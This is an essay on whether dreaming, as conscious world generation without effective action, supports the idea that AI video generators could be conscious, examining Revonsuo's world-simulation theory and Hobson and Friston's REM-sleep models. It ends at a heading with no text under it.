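# Dreaming as a precedent for conscious world generation without action

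## What dreaming is and what it is supposed to show

Dreaming is conscious experience during sleep, usually the experience of being somewhere and doing something there. *Dream engineering* (Carr, Haar and colleagues, 2020) quotes an ordinary example from a volunteer who spent a night in a sleep laboratory. The volunteer dreamed of waking up and leaving the bedroom, which looked exactly as it had the day before, while somebody took off the electrodes. *Dreaming of the sleep lab* records that other laboratory sleepers have dreamed of reporting their dreams or going home after the experiment. Dreams this vivid come most often from REM sleep. If the first volunteer was in REM sleep, their eyes were darting behind closed lids, their arms and legs were limp, and they perceived very little of what was happening in the real bedroom.

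A dreaming brain can produce an experienced world while it has almost no way of acting on the real one. Antti Revonsuo and J. Allan Hobson both built theories of consciousness on this fact. Revonsuo holds that all experience is a world simulated by the brain, and Hobson held that REM sleep runs the brain's model of the world off-line. If a sleeping brain can have a world without acting in one, could a machine that only generates worlds be conscious too? The answer depends largely on what exactly sleep switches off.

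### The body in REM sleep

Sleep researchers identify sleep stages by simultaneously recording electrical activity from the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements and muscle tone. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard criteria. In REM sleep, the brain waves are small and fairly fast, similar to those of waking, the eyes move rapidly, and muscle tone disappears. All other sleep is non-REM (NREM), which has three stages. N1 occurs as a person falls asleep, with slower waves and slow, rolling eye movements. N2 has sleep spindles, short bursts of waves at 12 to 16 cycles per second. N3, or deep sleep, has trains of large, slow waves at 0.5 to 4 cycles per second.

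The nervous system actively produces the loss of muscle tone in REM sleep, called muscle atonia. *REM Sleep at its Core* traces the circuit. A cluster of cells in the brainstem excites inhibitory neurons in the medulla and spinal cord, which inhibit the motor neurons that drive the skeletal muscles. Michael Chase's laboratory established the last link by recording from inside spinal motor neurons in cats. During REM sleep these neurons were further from their firing threshold, and strychnine, which blocks the transmitter glycine, reversed the change, as *Revisiting Antagonist Effects in Hypoglossal Nucleus* recounts. Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, disabled the inhibitory neurons in the medulla of rats. The animals still had REM sleep, but they kept their muscle tone and moved abnormally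 and violently. Because the block acts between the brain's higher motor areas and the muscles, it doesn't show how active those areas are.

Sleep also reduces sensory input, though less completely. *Dreaming as mind wandering* describes outside input in dreams as almost entirely blocked, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015, revised January 2026) describes it as "blocked or at least diminished". The second description is more accurate because some stimuli do enter dreams, often in altered form. When experimenters inflated a blood pressure cuff on a sleeper's leg, one resulting dream was of wearing strange shoes, and another was of watching somebody else's leg being run over.

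### Waking people up to ask

Researchers cannot observe dreams from outside, so they wake people and ask about them. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025), a review of the method, traces it back to at least 1937, when Loomis, Harvey and Hobart woke a sleeper by twisting a doorknob and got a report of someone making a noise like a train. Today, the experimenter watches the recordings until the chosen sleep stage appears, wakes the sleeper with a tone or by name, and immediately asks what was going through the sleeper's mind. David Foulkes introduced that wording because people asked "What were you dreaming?" left out experiences they would not call dreams. Researchers then sort the answers into three groups: experiences with some content, experiences the sleeper is sure of having had but cannot describe ("white dreams"), and no experience.

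The early numbers made REM sleep look like the only dreaming sleep. One large study of the 1950s got dreams from 80% of REM awakenings and 7% of NREM awakenings. The gap has narrowed a lot since. Tore Nielsen's review of 35 studies from 1953 to 2000 gave averages of 81.9% and 43%, and Stucky's review of 69 studies from 2000 to 2024 gives 83.4% and 59.5%. By stage, the average percentages in Stucky's review are these:

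| Stage | Experience with content | Experience, content forgotten | No experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 84.9 | 10 | 2 |
| N2 | 53.2 | 22 | 35.9 |
| N3 | 50.8 | 28.9 | 21.1 |
| REM | 83.4 | 7.1 | 13.2 |

(The rows do not add up to 100 because all 69 studies counted experiences with content and only 22 counted the rest.)

These percentages measure what people can report on waking, and they vary with the procedure. In Stucky's statistical model, calling sleepers by name yielded about 10 percentage points more recall than an alarm did, and sleeping at home about 14 points more than sleeping in a laboratory. The method of waking cannot change what a sleeper experienced beforehand, so at least some of the blank answers are probably forgotten dreams. The effect of sleep depth is also unsettled. Stucky found no significant difference between N2 and N3, whereas Wong and colleagues, who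 pooled 2,643 awakenings from 505 people, found that reports of experience became rarer as NREM sleep deepened. The argument about machines depends on some sleepers being conscious, not on an exact rate, and roughly four in five people describe something after REM awakenings.

### What counts as conscious, and what counts as a dream

"Conscious" here has the sense that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard: a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A person can be in such a state without being awake, responding to questions or reflecting on themselves. Someone who flees a fire in a dream, without knowing it is a dream, still feels fear and heat. Revonsuo (2019), in *Dreaming*, classes dreaming as a form of phenomenal consciousness, the technical term for consciousness in this sense. A few philosophers, most notably Norman Malcolm, have denied that dreams are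 experiences during sleep, but most now accept that they are.

Many researchers use "dream" to mean something more specific than any experience during sleep. The philosopher Jennifer Windt defines a dream as an immersive spatiotemporal hallucination that occurs during sleep or while falling asleep or waking up. It is a hallucination because the dreamer seems to encounter things that are not there. It is spatiotemporal and immersive because the dreamer is located in a here and now, rather than looking at it like a picture. The definition also assumes that dreamers can in principle report what they dreamed. It does not require a plot, a body or visual imagery. In *Locating the dream self in the dream world*, Windt points out that patients who have lost visual imagery from their dreams often still feel present in them. She considers this experience of being located in a here and now the simplest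 one that still involves a self.

By this standard, the percentages above include too much, because Wong and colleagues count any experience recalled from sleep as a dream, even a stray thought or a single image. How much this matters depends on the sleep stage. *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis* examines 133 reports. About three quarters of those from REM sleep contained an ongoing story, compared with 44% of those from N2. Isolated visual images made up 43% of the N2 reports and 15% of the REM reports. An isolated image might still come with a sense of place, so these figures do not directly measure dreaming in Windt's sense, but they explain why arguments about world generation rely on REM sleep.

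### Four things "passive" can mean

Dreaming is the standard example of consciousness without action, and dreamers look passive. But "passive" can mean at least four different things, and different meanings matter for different theories of consciousness.

"Without action" can mean that the dreamer has no effect on the world. Atonia stops most movement commands from changing the body's position or anything outside the body, but the eyes still move and small muscles twitch. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can even signal to an experimenter with agreed eye movements. In ordinary dreamers, commands to the limbs have almost no effect.

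"Without action" can also mean that the brain issues no movement command. Atonia cannot settle whether this is true of dreaming, because the brain may still be issuing commands that are blocked. Some evidence suggests that it does. Carr and colleagues cite brain scans of lucid dreamers in which dreaming of a hand movement coincided with activity in the sensorimotor cortex on the opposite side, which controls that hand. They also cite experiments in which dreamed movements appeared as faint twitches of the forearm.

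A person might instead mean felt agency, the experience of being the one who does or decides something. Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, distinguishes the sense of acting with a body, the sense of directing one's attention, and the sense of controlling one's thoughts. He argues from bodiless dreams that someone who experiences themselves as only a point in space can still have either of the last two. Felt agency may also change with age. Windt cites work by Foulkes suggesting that the self in children's dreams starts as an onlooker and only gradually becomes a participant.

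Finally, "passive" can mean that the system does not select among possible actions, such as running or hiding, based on the situation. The feeling of choosing is a poor guide to whether this selection happens. A dreamer may seem to choose the left-hand door when the dream would have led there anyway, and an experienced driver changes gear without feeling that they chose to. Philosophers have debated a related question, whether producing dream imagery is itself something people do. Jonathan Ichikawa thinks the imagery is subject to the will even when nobody is deliberately controlling it, and cites lucid dreams as evidence. Cecily Whiteley objects that people with aphantasia, who cannot call up mental images at will, often still dream in images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her point is that if dreaming is a kind of imagining, it must be one in which the person is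 not an agent. Even if she is right, the self inside the dream might still select among actions.

A dream can easily be passive in one of these senses and active in another. The laboratory volunteer did not leave the bedroom while dreaming, yet the brain may well have issued commands for getting up. In the dream, getting up presumably felt like the volunteer's own action, while the removal of the electrodes felt like someone else's. A morning report of a few sentences does not show whether any selecting took place.

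### From dreamers to machines

The machines in question are neural video generators, trained networks that produce video frames from text, images or earlier frames. Some, called interactive world models, also take a user's or program's actions as input and produce the frames that follow.

The argument that leads from dreamers to these machines has five steps:

1. People who dream are conscious while they dream.
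2. While they dream, they act on nothing.
3. So effective action at the time is not necessary for consciousness.
4. So generating a world is enough for consciousness.
5. So a machine that generates worlds could be conscious.

The first three steps hold up fairly well. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary, so the argument needs only one conscious dreamer who is affecting nothing, even if some sleepers report nothing and some dreamers twitch. However, step 3 rules out fairly little. It concerns only effective action, so it is compatible with a theory on which consciousness needs movement commands or selection among actions. It also concerns only action at the time of the dream. Every adult dreamer has spent years moving a body, and steps 1 and 2 don't show that a brain without that past would dream.

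Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because showing that one thing is unnecessary does not show that the rest is sufficient. Someone who last ate yesterday is alive, so eating at this moment is not necessary for being alive, but it does not follow that breathing is enough, or that the person could have got this far without ever eating. Similarly, the dreamer generates a world and is conscious without acting effectively. Step 4 is the claim that anything that generates a world is conscious, and the dreamer cannot show this because hardly anything besides effective action is missing. The dreamer still has a living body with a heartbeat, a brainstem that regulates sleep and waking, a store of memories, probably a stream of blocked movement commands, and usually a self at the centre of the scene. Consciousness might depend on generating a world together with any of these.

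Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires a further premise, that none of those other things matters. Dream research can support parts of this premise by finding dreamers who lack one of them, and bodiless dreams are a start. But it can only show which things a living human brain can dream without. Even the people who take dreaming most seriously don't claim to know what would be sufficient. Revonsuo writes that it is "still a mystery" how neural activity produces the world a dreamer experiences.

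The phrase "generating a world" is also ambiguous. It could mean generating a world that somebody is present in, which is what Windt means by a dreamed world. Step 4 is then trivially true, because it means only that whoever experiences a world has experiences, and step 5 requires separate evidence that a video generator generates a world in this sense. The phrase could also mean producing a detailed and coherent sequence of images. Video generators plainly do that, but step 4 is then a substantial claim that the case of dreaming does not establish.

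## Revonsuo: consciousness is a world simulated by the brain

The central claim of Antti Revonsuo, a cognitive neuroscientist at the universities of Skövde and Turku, is that dreaming and waking experience are the same kind of thing, a world simulated by the brain with a self at its centre. They differ because the senses keep shaping the simulation while a person is awake and mostly don't during a dream. Revonsuo first described consciousness as a virtual reality in the brain in a 1995 paper, and he defended the idea at length in his book *Inner Presence* (2006). *The Avatars in the Machine* (Revonsuo, Tuominen and Valli, 2015) extended it to the people who appear in dreams.

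The neuroscientists Rodolfo Llinás and Denis Paré published an earlier version of this idea in 1991. They argued that the brain produces consciousness on its own, through activity in the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. On their account, the senses constrain this ongoing activity rather than bringing experience in from outside, and in dreaming the same activity runs without that constraint. Llinás and Paré thought this was easy to accept, given how complete the sights and sounds of dreams are. But they argued mostly from the physiology that dreaming and waking share, and Revonsuo and colleagues note that they did not examine in detail what dreams are like, which is where Revonsuo's theory starts.

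### What the simulation contains

The simulation centres on a virtual self that has the sense of being present. This self is surrounded by a virtual place containing virtual objects, including animals and other people. The term "virtual" applies to waking experience too, because in Revonsuo's view the staircase that a waking person sees is part of a model in the brain, even though there is also a physical staircase.

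The brain has to put each virtual object together from features such as colour, shape and motion, a process known as binding. Binding sometimes goes wrong in dreams, and Revonsuo explains many bizarre dream figures as the resulting combinations of ordinary features that don't belong together.

Dream characters give some idea of how realistic the simulation is. Revonsuo and Tarkko found something unrealistic about 53% of them, but around 90% looked like their waking counterparts. Their speech and behaviour were odd more often than their appearance. Characters suddenly appearing, turning into somebody else or vanishing made up less than 5% of the features studied. Dreamers can also identify characters without relying on appearance. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, they recognised about 12% of characters by "just knowing" who they were. The dream self, by contrast, is seldom distorted.

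### Dreaming as a model system

Revonsuo proposes dreaming as the model system for consciousness. In biology, a model system is something that shows a general process in a form convenient to study, as fruit flies do for inheritance. When someone awake sees a red cup, they also receive light from it, move their eyes and perhaps reach for the handle, and it is hard to tell which of these belong to the experience and which only accompany it. Someone dreaming of a red cup has the experience without the light or the cup.

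Leary (2006), in a review of *Inner Presence*, identifies three theses on which the proposal rests: the dreaming brain supports consciousness, that consciousness includes the full range of contents, and dream experience has a similar overall form to waking experience. If all three are true, a dream already involves everything needed to make a world appear. Revonsuo describes waking perception as the same process with the senses connected. Mudrik and Lamy (2007), in their review of the book, quote his word for this, "telepresence", which normally means the feeling of being somewhere else that an operator gets from a remote camera. In waking perception, the brain's simulation tracks the signals from outside, and the person feels present in the outside world.

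The three theses don't prove this last claim. Two experiences can be alike and still differ in nature. A philosopher who thinks that seeing a cup is a direct relation to the cup can agree that dreamed cups are simulations but deny that seen cups are. Revonsuo's view has the advantage of being simpler, since it needs only one mechanism where this philosopher's needs two. The argument about action relies only on dreams, so it doesn't depend on whether seen cups are simulations too.

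Leary himself objects to the second thesis. He argues that someone who has only ever seen in black and white could not dream in colour, so dreams get their contents from waking life, and dreaming has almost no content of its own to study. This conclusion is too strong, because a colour first seen in waking life is still present in the dream, and researchers can still study what keeps it there while the eyes are shut. But Leary makes a fair point about the origins of dream contents, which is discussed further below.

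### The argument against externalist theories

Several theories of consciousness make it depend partly on things outside the brain. O'Regan and Noë's 2001 sensorimotor theory attributes visual experience to our ways of acting and sensing, such as how the view changes as we move. Enactive theories, which Thompson and Varela defended the same year, locate the mind in the whole organism as it interacts with its surroundings. Revonsuo thinks dreaming refutes any of these theories that treat interaction with the environment as constitutive of consciousness (part of what consciousness is).

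Constituting something is different from causing it. Wind causes a wave at sea and water constitutes it. The wave can roll on after the wind has dropped, but there is no wave without the water. With that distinction in place, the argument is short:

1. If interaction with the environment is part of what consciousness is, nobody is conscious without it.
2. In REM sleep people regularly have rich experiences while isolated from their environment, neither perceiving it nor acting on it.
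3. So interaction with the environment is not part of what consciousness is.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Premise 2 is slightly false as stated, because some stimuli do get into dreams. This doesn't help the externalist much, since the sleeper who dreamed of strange shoes was in contact with a pressure cuff, not shoes. An externalist could say that a little outside stimulation is enough to keep a dreamer conscious, but the theory would then no longer explain why the dreamer experiences these things and not others, which was a large part of its appeal.

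Revonsuo makes a similar argument about the body. A dreamer may be running while the physical body lies still, so the position of the physical body does not determine what body the dreamer experiences. According to Mudrik and Lamy, he infers from such cases that the "locus of control" for consciousness, a term he takes from the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson, is in the brain. Mudrik and Lamy point out that this changes the question from where consciousness is to where its locus of control is. The two can be in different places, as when a thermostat controls the warmth of a room but does not contain it. So even if dreaming shows that the brain controls consciousness, a further argument is needed to show that consciousness is located in the brain.

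### Present interaction, a body and a past

The argument from dreaming is about as good as arguments in this field get against a theory that says consciousness requires current interaction with the world. In *Inner Presence*, Revonsuo draws a stronger conclusion, that consciousness does not depend on the mechanisms that carry sensory input to the brain or motor output away from it. Dreaming doesn't show this, because dreamers still have those mechanisms, and sleep only reduces or blocks the signals they carry. Finding out whether consciousness depends on having them would require studying people who lost them or never had them. Enactive theorists add that a dreamer's brain is still connected to a body.

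The argument gives even less support for independence from a past, because dreams plainly draw on one. Schredl found old schoolmates in about 5% of the dreams that one person recorded over some twenty years, long after the dreamer had lost touch with them. A one-day class reunion raised the figure for a long time afterwards. In another series of over three hundred dreams, the character who appeared most often was the dreamer's dead sister. These findings show that ordinary adults' dreams are full of their pasts, but they don't prove that a brain without a past could not dream.

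Revonsuo can accept all these findings. On his account, a full explanation of dreaming includes the dreamer's recent experiences, how dreaming developed in childhood and how it evolved. He treats these as causes of the dream, but holds that the experience itself consists of what the brain is doing at the time. It follows that a newly assembled brain with the right organisation and no past could dream. Reports from ordinary dreamers cannot test this, because every ordinary dreamer has a past.

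### Threats, strangers and things to do

Revonsuo's threat simulation theory, published in 2000, proposes that dreaming evolved because it let our ancestors practise dealing with danger in safety. The dream presents an enemy or an accident, and the dreamer practises recognising and responding to it. Nightmares, recurrent dreams and the dreams of traumatised people fit the theory well. So do the dreams of new mothers, in which the baby is often in peril and the mother tries to protect it. On this view, a nightmare may serve the purpose for which dreaming evolved even when it ruins someone's sleep.

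According to social simulation theory, the main subject of *The Avatars in the Machine*, dreams also give people practice at dealing with others. The rival continuity hypothesis is that dreams simply reflect waking life. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare dreams with waking experience in the same people and look for things that dreams exaggerate. McNamara and colleagues did this in 2005 by paging fifteen volunteers at random moments, awake and asleep, over two weeks. About half of the people in the dreams were strangers, compared with a quarter of those in the waking reports. The same group later compared 100 reports each from REM sleep, NREM sleep and waking, counting instances of working out what somebody else was thinking or feeling. There were 39 in the REM reports, 29 in the NREM reports and 12 in the waking reports.

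Other findings don't fit the theory well. Friendly encounters were no more common in dreams than in waking life, and in older dream collections the recipient immediately returned a friendly act less than 10% of the time. The excess of strangers and mindreading in dreams also doesn't show that the practice improves waking skills, which a theory of what dreaming is for must eventually show. Revonsuo and colleagues say they don't yet know how strong the case for social simulation will be.

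Both theories give the dream self things to do. Strauch and Meier looked at 140 REM dreams in which the dream self had an active part. It interacted with other characters in nearly half of them and acted jointly with them in another fifth. (They chose these dreams because the self was active, so the figures don't show how often it is.) If dreaming is practice at escaping, the sleeping brain presumably has to use some of the machinery that picks an escape route when a person is awake. Merely watching an escape might improve the ability to recognise danger, but it would give little practice at responding. So if Revonsuo is right about the function of dreams, they are a poor example of a world generated without any selection among actions. They do lack effective action, which makes the practice safer because the dreamer doesn't physically run from the attackers. *The Simulation Theories of Dreaming*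 (Revonsuo, Tuominen and Valli, 2015), a reply to the sleep researcher Martin Dresler, lists isolation from motor activity among the preconditions for running such realistic simulations in a sleeping brain.

The world-simulation account doesn't depend on these theories, because dreams could be simulated worlds even if they had no function. It describes the form that all dreams take, whereas the threat and social simulation theories are meant to explain why certain contents appear in them. The same reply treats Hobson's theory of protoconsciousness as another simulation theory, about how that form first develops.

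### Experience as a level of organisation

Revonsuo calls his general position biological realism. In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, the opening chapter of *Inner Presence*, he states its core assumption, that consciousness is a real and natural biological phenomenon and "literally resides within the confines of the brain". By "real" he means that it has causal powers of its own and is not an illusion or a mere by-product of brain activity.

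Revonsuo's position assumes that nature is organised in levels. Molecules make up cells, cells make up a heart, and the heart does something that no single cell in it can do. Revonsuo thinks experience is another such level, above the firing of neurons, and calls it the phenomenal level of organisation. On his view, which he calls "weak emergent materialism", experience is wholly physical, it appears only when the lower levels have the right organisation, and science should eventually be able to explain how. Dreaming and waking are then the same biological level, active under different conditions.

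For this reason Revonsuo wants to find the mechanisms that constitute consciousness, not just its neural correlates, the brain activity that regularly goes along with it. He has proposed an imaginary test, the Dream Catcher, of whether science has found these mechanisms. One team records whatever it wants from the brain of a person in REM sleep, but it learns nothing about the dream and may not use known correlations between brain activity and experience. A second team wakes the dreamer and asks about the dream. Each team then builds a three-dimensional computer animation of the dream. After a hundred dreamers, independent judges try to match the two sets of animations. If they can, Revonsuo says, science has found the constitutive mechanisms.

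Mudrik and Lamy doubt that success would settle as much as Revonsuo hopes. A dualist who believes that mind and matter run in perfect parallel would also expect the judges to succeed. The test also illustrates the difference between a dream and a record of one, which matters for video generators. Each team produces a computer animation, perhaps a very accurate one, that shows the judges what the sleeper experienced, and the test doesn't require the animation to be a dream itself.

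### Who uses the virtual reality?

An ordinary virtual reality has a user, who wears a headset and whose movements control an avatar, the figure that represents them in the virtual world. If the brain runs a virtual reality, it seems to need a user too. That user can't be a small viewer inside the head, because the viewer's experience would need explaining in turn, and so on without end. The sleeper in bed doesn't qualify either, because they aren't watching the dream from outside.

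Revonsuo stops the regress by placing the self inside the simulation. No separate self controls the dream self, and for as long as the dream lasts, the dreamer is the dream self. Revonsuo and colleagues accordingly define dreaming as a simulated perceptual world inhabited by a simulated self.

It leaves a puzzle about the other characters, though. A typical dream has two to four of them. They are simulated people too, and they seem to have minds of their own, so much so that the dreamer can't predict what they will say. Yet the dreamer experiences the scene from only one point of view, and there is no sign that anyone experiences it from the other characters' points of view. So being a simulated person is not enough to make something a subject. It may not be necessary either, if some dreams have no self in them.

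Revonsuo can give a deeper answer, based on biological realism. On his account, the dreamed world and everybody in it consist of experienced features, such as colours as they look and voices as they sound. A simulation made of experience doesn't need a user to turn it into experience. But this takes for granted what a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain. Revonsuo, Tuominen and Valli acknowledge this when they write that the people in our dreams may be almost as mysterious as a Cartesian ghost, the immaterial soul that Descartes placed in the body.

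### From brains to software

Revonsuo borrows words such as "avatar" from virtual reality technology to describe what experience is like, but he looks to biology for what it is. His use of the phrase "virtual reality in the brain" therefore doesn't mean that he thinks of the brain as a kind of computer, or that a computer might do the same job. In a later chapter, *Biological naturalism and biological realism* (2018), he writes that higher-level neurophysiological processes inside the brain both produce consciousness and realise it. The University of Skövde's description of his research places his theory close to the biological naturalism of John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding.

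In *Inner Presence*, Revonsuo writes about machines and information with reserve but without hostility. He notes that if consciousness were fundamentally a matter of information, it would be present in all kinds of physical systems, even extremely simple ones. He lists robotics with quantum mechanics and shamanism among the fields that might conceivably help to explain consciousness but that nobody knows in advance to be relevant. He holds that anyone who claims such a field is relevant has to connect it to actual experiences and testable predictions.

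Revonsuo's view therefore doesn't support inferring that a video generator is conscious from the fact that a dreaming brain is. The brain's simulation needs no user because it consists of experience, and we have no independent reason to think the same of a generator's frames. They appear to be like the Dream Catcher animations, which are pictures that become part of an experience when a person looks at them. Making the frames more detailed or coherent, or putting a character in the middle of every scene, would not change this.

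Biological realism comes close to ruling out conscious software, but on weaker grounds than it may seem. Revonsuo presents its core as the starting assumption of a research programme, to be judged by how much the programme eventually explains. He grants that the plausibility of such commitments "often comes down to subjective intuitions and tastes". The claim that consciousness is a biological level in brains also leaves open whether anything else could have a level like it. That depends on which mechanisms constitute the level, which nobody knows. If they involve the chemistry of living cells, software would be ruled out. If they are a pattern of organisation that other materials could carry, an artificial system might have them, although it would need that pattern and not merely similar output.

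Someone who wants to extend the precedent to machines could also keep the description of the simulated world and drop the biology, as Metzinger's account of dreams allows. He describes a dream as a single global model of a world, set in a present moment, which the dreamer takes for reality because they can't recognise it as a model. This description doesn't mention neurons, so a machine might in principle satisfy it, though dreams alone can't show that satisfying it is enough for consciousness.

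## Hobson and Friston: REM sleep runs the brain's model of the world off-line

J. Allan Hobson, a psychiatrist and sleep researcher at Harvard, also came to describe dreaming as a virtual reality, but he started from the brainstem rather than from what dreams are like. He wanted to know what physically changes when the brain falls asleep, and why one state of sleep is so full of dreams. Over almost forty years, his answer grew from a theory of how dreams arise into a theory of how consciousness develops, which he and the neuroscientist Karl Friston eventually put in mathematical terms.

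### From activation-synthesis to AIM

Hobson and Robert McCarley published the activation-synthesis hypothesis in 1977. It proposes that the brainstem activates the forebrain during REM sleep without any outside stimulus. The forebrain then treats this activity as if it had come from the senses and puts together a scene that fits it. Hobson and McCarley argued that dreams are strange because the forebrain has to build the scene from disjointed material, whereas Freud had explained the strangeness as the disguise of a forbidden wish.

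They thought some of this material consisted of PGO waves, bursts of activity in the pons (part of the brainstem), the thalamus and the visual cortex. In cats, these waves carry information about which way the eyes are about to move. A sleeping brain can make sense of such a signal by producing something for the eyes to look at.

Activation alone can't explain dreaming, because the brain is also active when a person is awake. Hobson's later AIM model therefore describes the state of a brain with three variables. Activation (A) is the brain's overall level of activity. Input-output gating (I) is how freely sensory signals get in and motor commands get out. Modulation (M) is the balance between two kinds of chemical that brainstem cells release widely in the brain: amines such as noradrenaline and serotonin on one side, and acetylcholine on the other. Hobson gives each state a rough position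 on these scales, not exact numbers:

| State | Activation | Input-output gating | Modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | High | High (gates open) | High (amines strong) |
| NREM sleep | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate (amines reduced) |
| REM sleep | High | Low (gates closed) | Low (amines nearly absent, acetylcholine strong) |

Hobson calls NREM sleep intermediate between waking and REM sleep in every respect. That can't be right for activation, which is high in both waking and REM sleep. NREM activation is intermediate only on a scale that extends down to coma.

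On this model, a dreaming brain is as active as a waking one but cut off from the world and chemically different. Hobson suggests that the lack of amines explains why dreamers remember so little, accept absurdities and fail to notice that they are dreaming. Lucid dreams fall between REM sleep and waking. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* (Hobson, Hong and Friston, 2014) cites consistent EEG recordings by Ursula Voss, in which frontal lobe activation was lowest in ordinary dreams, higher in lucid dreams and highest in waking.

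The model is crude in places. Nobody could measure M in living people when Hobson set out the 2009 version, and a single value for activation leaves out large differences between brain regions. In REM sleep the amygdala, which is important for emotion, is more active than in waking, while part of the prefrontal cortex is less active. The gating variable also combines the loss of input with the loss of output, which matter separately to the argument about action. Ordinary REM sleep reduces input and output together, so it can't show by itself what either loss does to experience.

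### A virtual world before birth

In humans, REM sleep peaks in the last three months before birth, when there is very little to dream about. Hobson and colleagues cite estimates that a fetus at 30 weeks spends all its time in REM sleep. The amount drops steeply after birth and levels off at about an hour and a half a day. Yet Hobson thought that adult dreams, with a story and a self, begin no earlier than age five and perhaps as late as eight. If he was right, REM sleep must be doing something for years before it produces such dreams.

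In 2009, Hobson proposed that early REM sleep builds the machinery of consciousness. He called this early state of brain organisation protoconsciousness. Genes can determine where a neuron sits and which chemicals it uses, but circuits also need exercise to become fully functional, as the visual system needs light. REM sleep could exercise a fetus's circuits from inside, by activating the forebrain in an organised way long before the senses provide much input. Michel Jouvet, who discovered the muscle atonia of REM sleep, had suggested decades earlier that REM sleep rehearses instinctive behaviour.

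In Hobson's account, this exercise produces an innate generator of virtual reality. It contains built-in predictions about space and time, which experience later adjusts. It also contains what he calls a protoself, an imaginary agent that moves through an invented space and feels strong emotion. The protoself's movements come from circuits in the brainstem and elsewhere that produce fixed patterns of action, such as the rhythm of walking, and not from its own choices. At first the protoself is just the brain's way of explaining these automatic movements. It takes responsibility for them only later, like an adult who stumbles and then feels that they meant to step that way.

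To describe how consciousness develops, Hobson borrowed the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's distinction between primary and secondary consciousness. Primary consciousness is simple awareness with perception and emotion, and researchers ascribe it to most mammals. Secondary consciousness adds self-reflection, abstract thought, will and awareness of being aware, and on Hobson's account it depends on language. Adult dreams mostly involve primary consciousness. A dreamer may see a tiger in the kitchen in great detail and be terrified of it without wondering how it got there. Hobson thought that REM sleep lays the foundations of primary consciousness, that secondary consciousness builds on it as the cortex matures, and that nightly REM sleep maintains both for the rest of life.

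He also argued that the generator has built-in scenarios for organising waking experience. People can connect no more than about 20% of their dream material to events they remember, and he inferred that the rest might come from these scenarios. The inference is weak, because a dream could combine a forgotten street with a face from an old film without the dreamer recognising either. The finding shows that dreams are not replays of remembered events, but it doesn't show that the material existed before experience.

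### Commands without movement, and a world without awareness

Hobson's theory is a less helpful precedent than it first appears for a machine that generates worlds and does nothing else. In a table comparing waking, NREM sleep and REM sleep, he describes movement as continuous and voluntary in waking, episodic and involuntary in NREM sleep, and "commanded but inhibited" in REM sleep. On his account, the dreaming brain still issues commands to run or climb, and only effective action is missing. The discussion below covers how far experiments on eye movements and blocked commands support him.

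Hobson thought that these commands come from the brainstem rather than from the dream self. The brainstem starts a pattern of movement, and the dreamer experiences it as their own act. He considered dreamers' belief that they control what they do in the dream an illusion, like the one Benjamin Libet and Daniel Wegner had claimed to find in waking decisions.

Hobson's account of early development is a bigger problem for the precedent. According to Hobson, the brain of a fetus in REM sleep already has a world model with an agent, a space and emotions, but this state is "at first not associated with awareness". Children become aware of it only once they can integrate the experience. If that is right, a brain can generate a virtual world for years without being conscious of it. This would refute the claim that generating a world is enough for consciousness, which Hobson's theory was supposed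 to support.

How much this shows depends on what Hobson meant by "awareness", and he was not consistent. In the same passage, he wrote that the protoself experiences strong emotion, which is hard to reconcile with having no awareness at all. Elsewhere he wrote that primary consciousness declines after birth as secondary consciousness grows, so a newborn should have plenty of it. In 2014 he and his colleagues went further and stated as fact that dream consciousness arises in the womb, months before waking consciousness. Perhaps he only meant that the fetus lacks awareness of its own awareness. On that reading, the fetus in his theory is conscious and so is not an example of unconscious world generation. Fetuses can't report dreams, and the available evidence from before birth, eye movements and brain activity, fits both readings equally well.

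### A generative model with the senses turned down

Friston contributed the free energy principle, a general theory of what the brain does. It treats the brain as a generative model of its sensory input, which predicts what a person would see, hear and feel if the world were a certain way. In *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, Hobson and Friston (2012) identify this model with Hobson's virtual-reality generator. They describe the brain as working by predictive coding, in which higher levels send predictions to lower levels, lower levels send back prediction errors, and the higher levels revise their predictions to reduce the errors.

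In Friston's theory, the brain gives each prediction error a weight, called its precision, based on how reliable it estimates the signal to be. A vague shape seen in fog, for example, should change a person's mind less than one seen in sunlight. Hobson and Friston propose that amines set this weight for the senses. When amine levels fall in sleep, sensory errors lose nearly all their influence, while acetylcholine keeps errors at higher levels of the brain influential. The model keeps making predictions, but the outside world can barely correct them.

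Hobson and Friston give the example of a farmer who dreams of his farm. It looks like no farm he has ever seen, but without sensory errors to correct this belief, he is satisfied that it is his. In their theory, the same mechanism explains why dreams seldom startle people as much as they should, because being startled requires a precise sensory prediction error, and sleep turns those off.

The theory also accommodates activation-synthesis. The brainstem keeps producing signals related to eye movements, and higher areas of the brain must explain them. A plausible explanation for a sudden turn of the eyes is that something interesting has appeared, so the brain supplies an interesting object. Hobson and Friston argue that dream perception explains unexpected signals from the system that moves the eyes, whereas waking perception explains unexpected signals from the eyes themselves.

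Friston thinks of a motor command as a prediction of how the body will feel once it has moved, rather than as an instruction to contract a muscle. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the sensations match. A copy of the prediction, called corollary discharge, also goes to sensory areas. In sleep the brain still makes these predictions, but the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations has less effect on the reflexes, so the arm stays where it is. The eyes still move, and Hobson and Friston suggest that this is because moving them doesn't disturb the sleeper's posture.

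In the mathematics, action is the only process that depends entirely on sensory error. If sensory error disappears, no action is better than any other, but perception and learning can carry on. This is a formal version of the idea that experience can continue without effective action. The model still generates the predictions that would move the body during waking, however, so the mathematics doesn't describe a brain from which action has vanished.

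### Simplifying the model overnight

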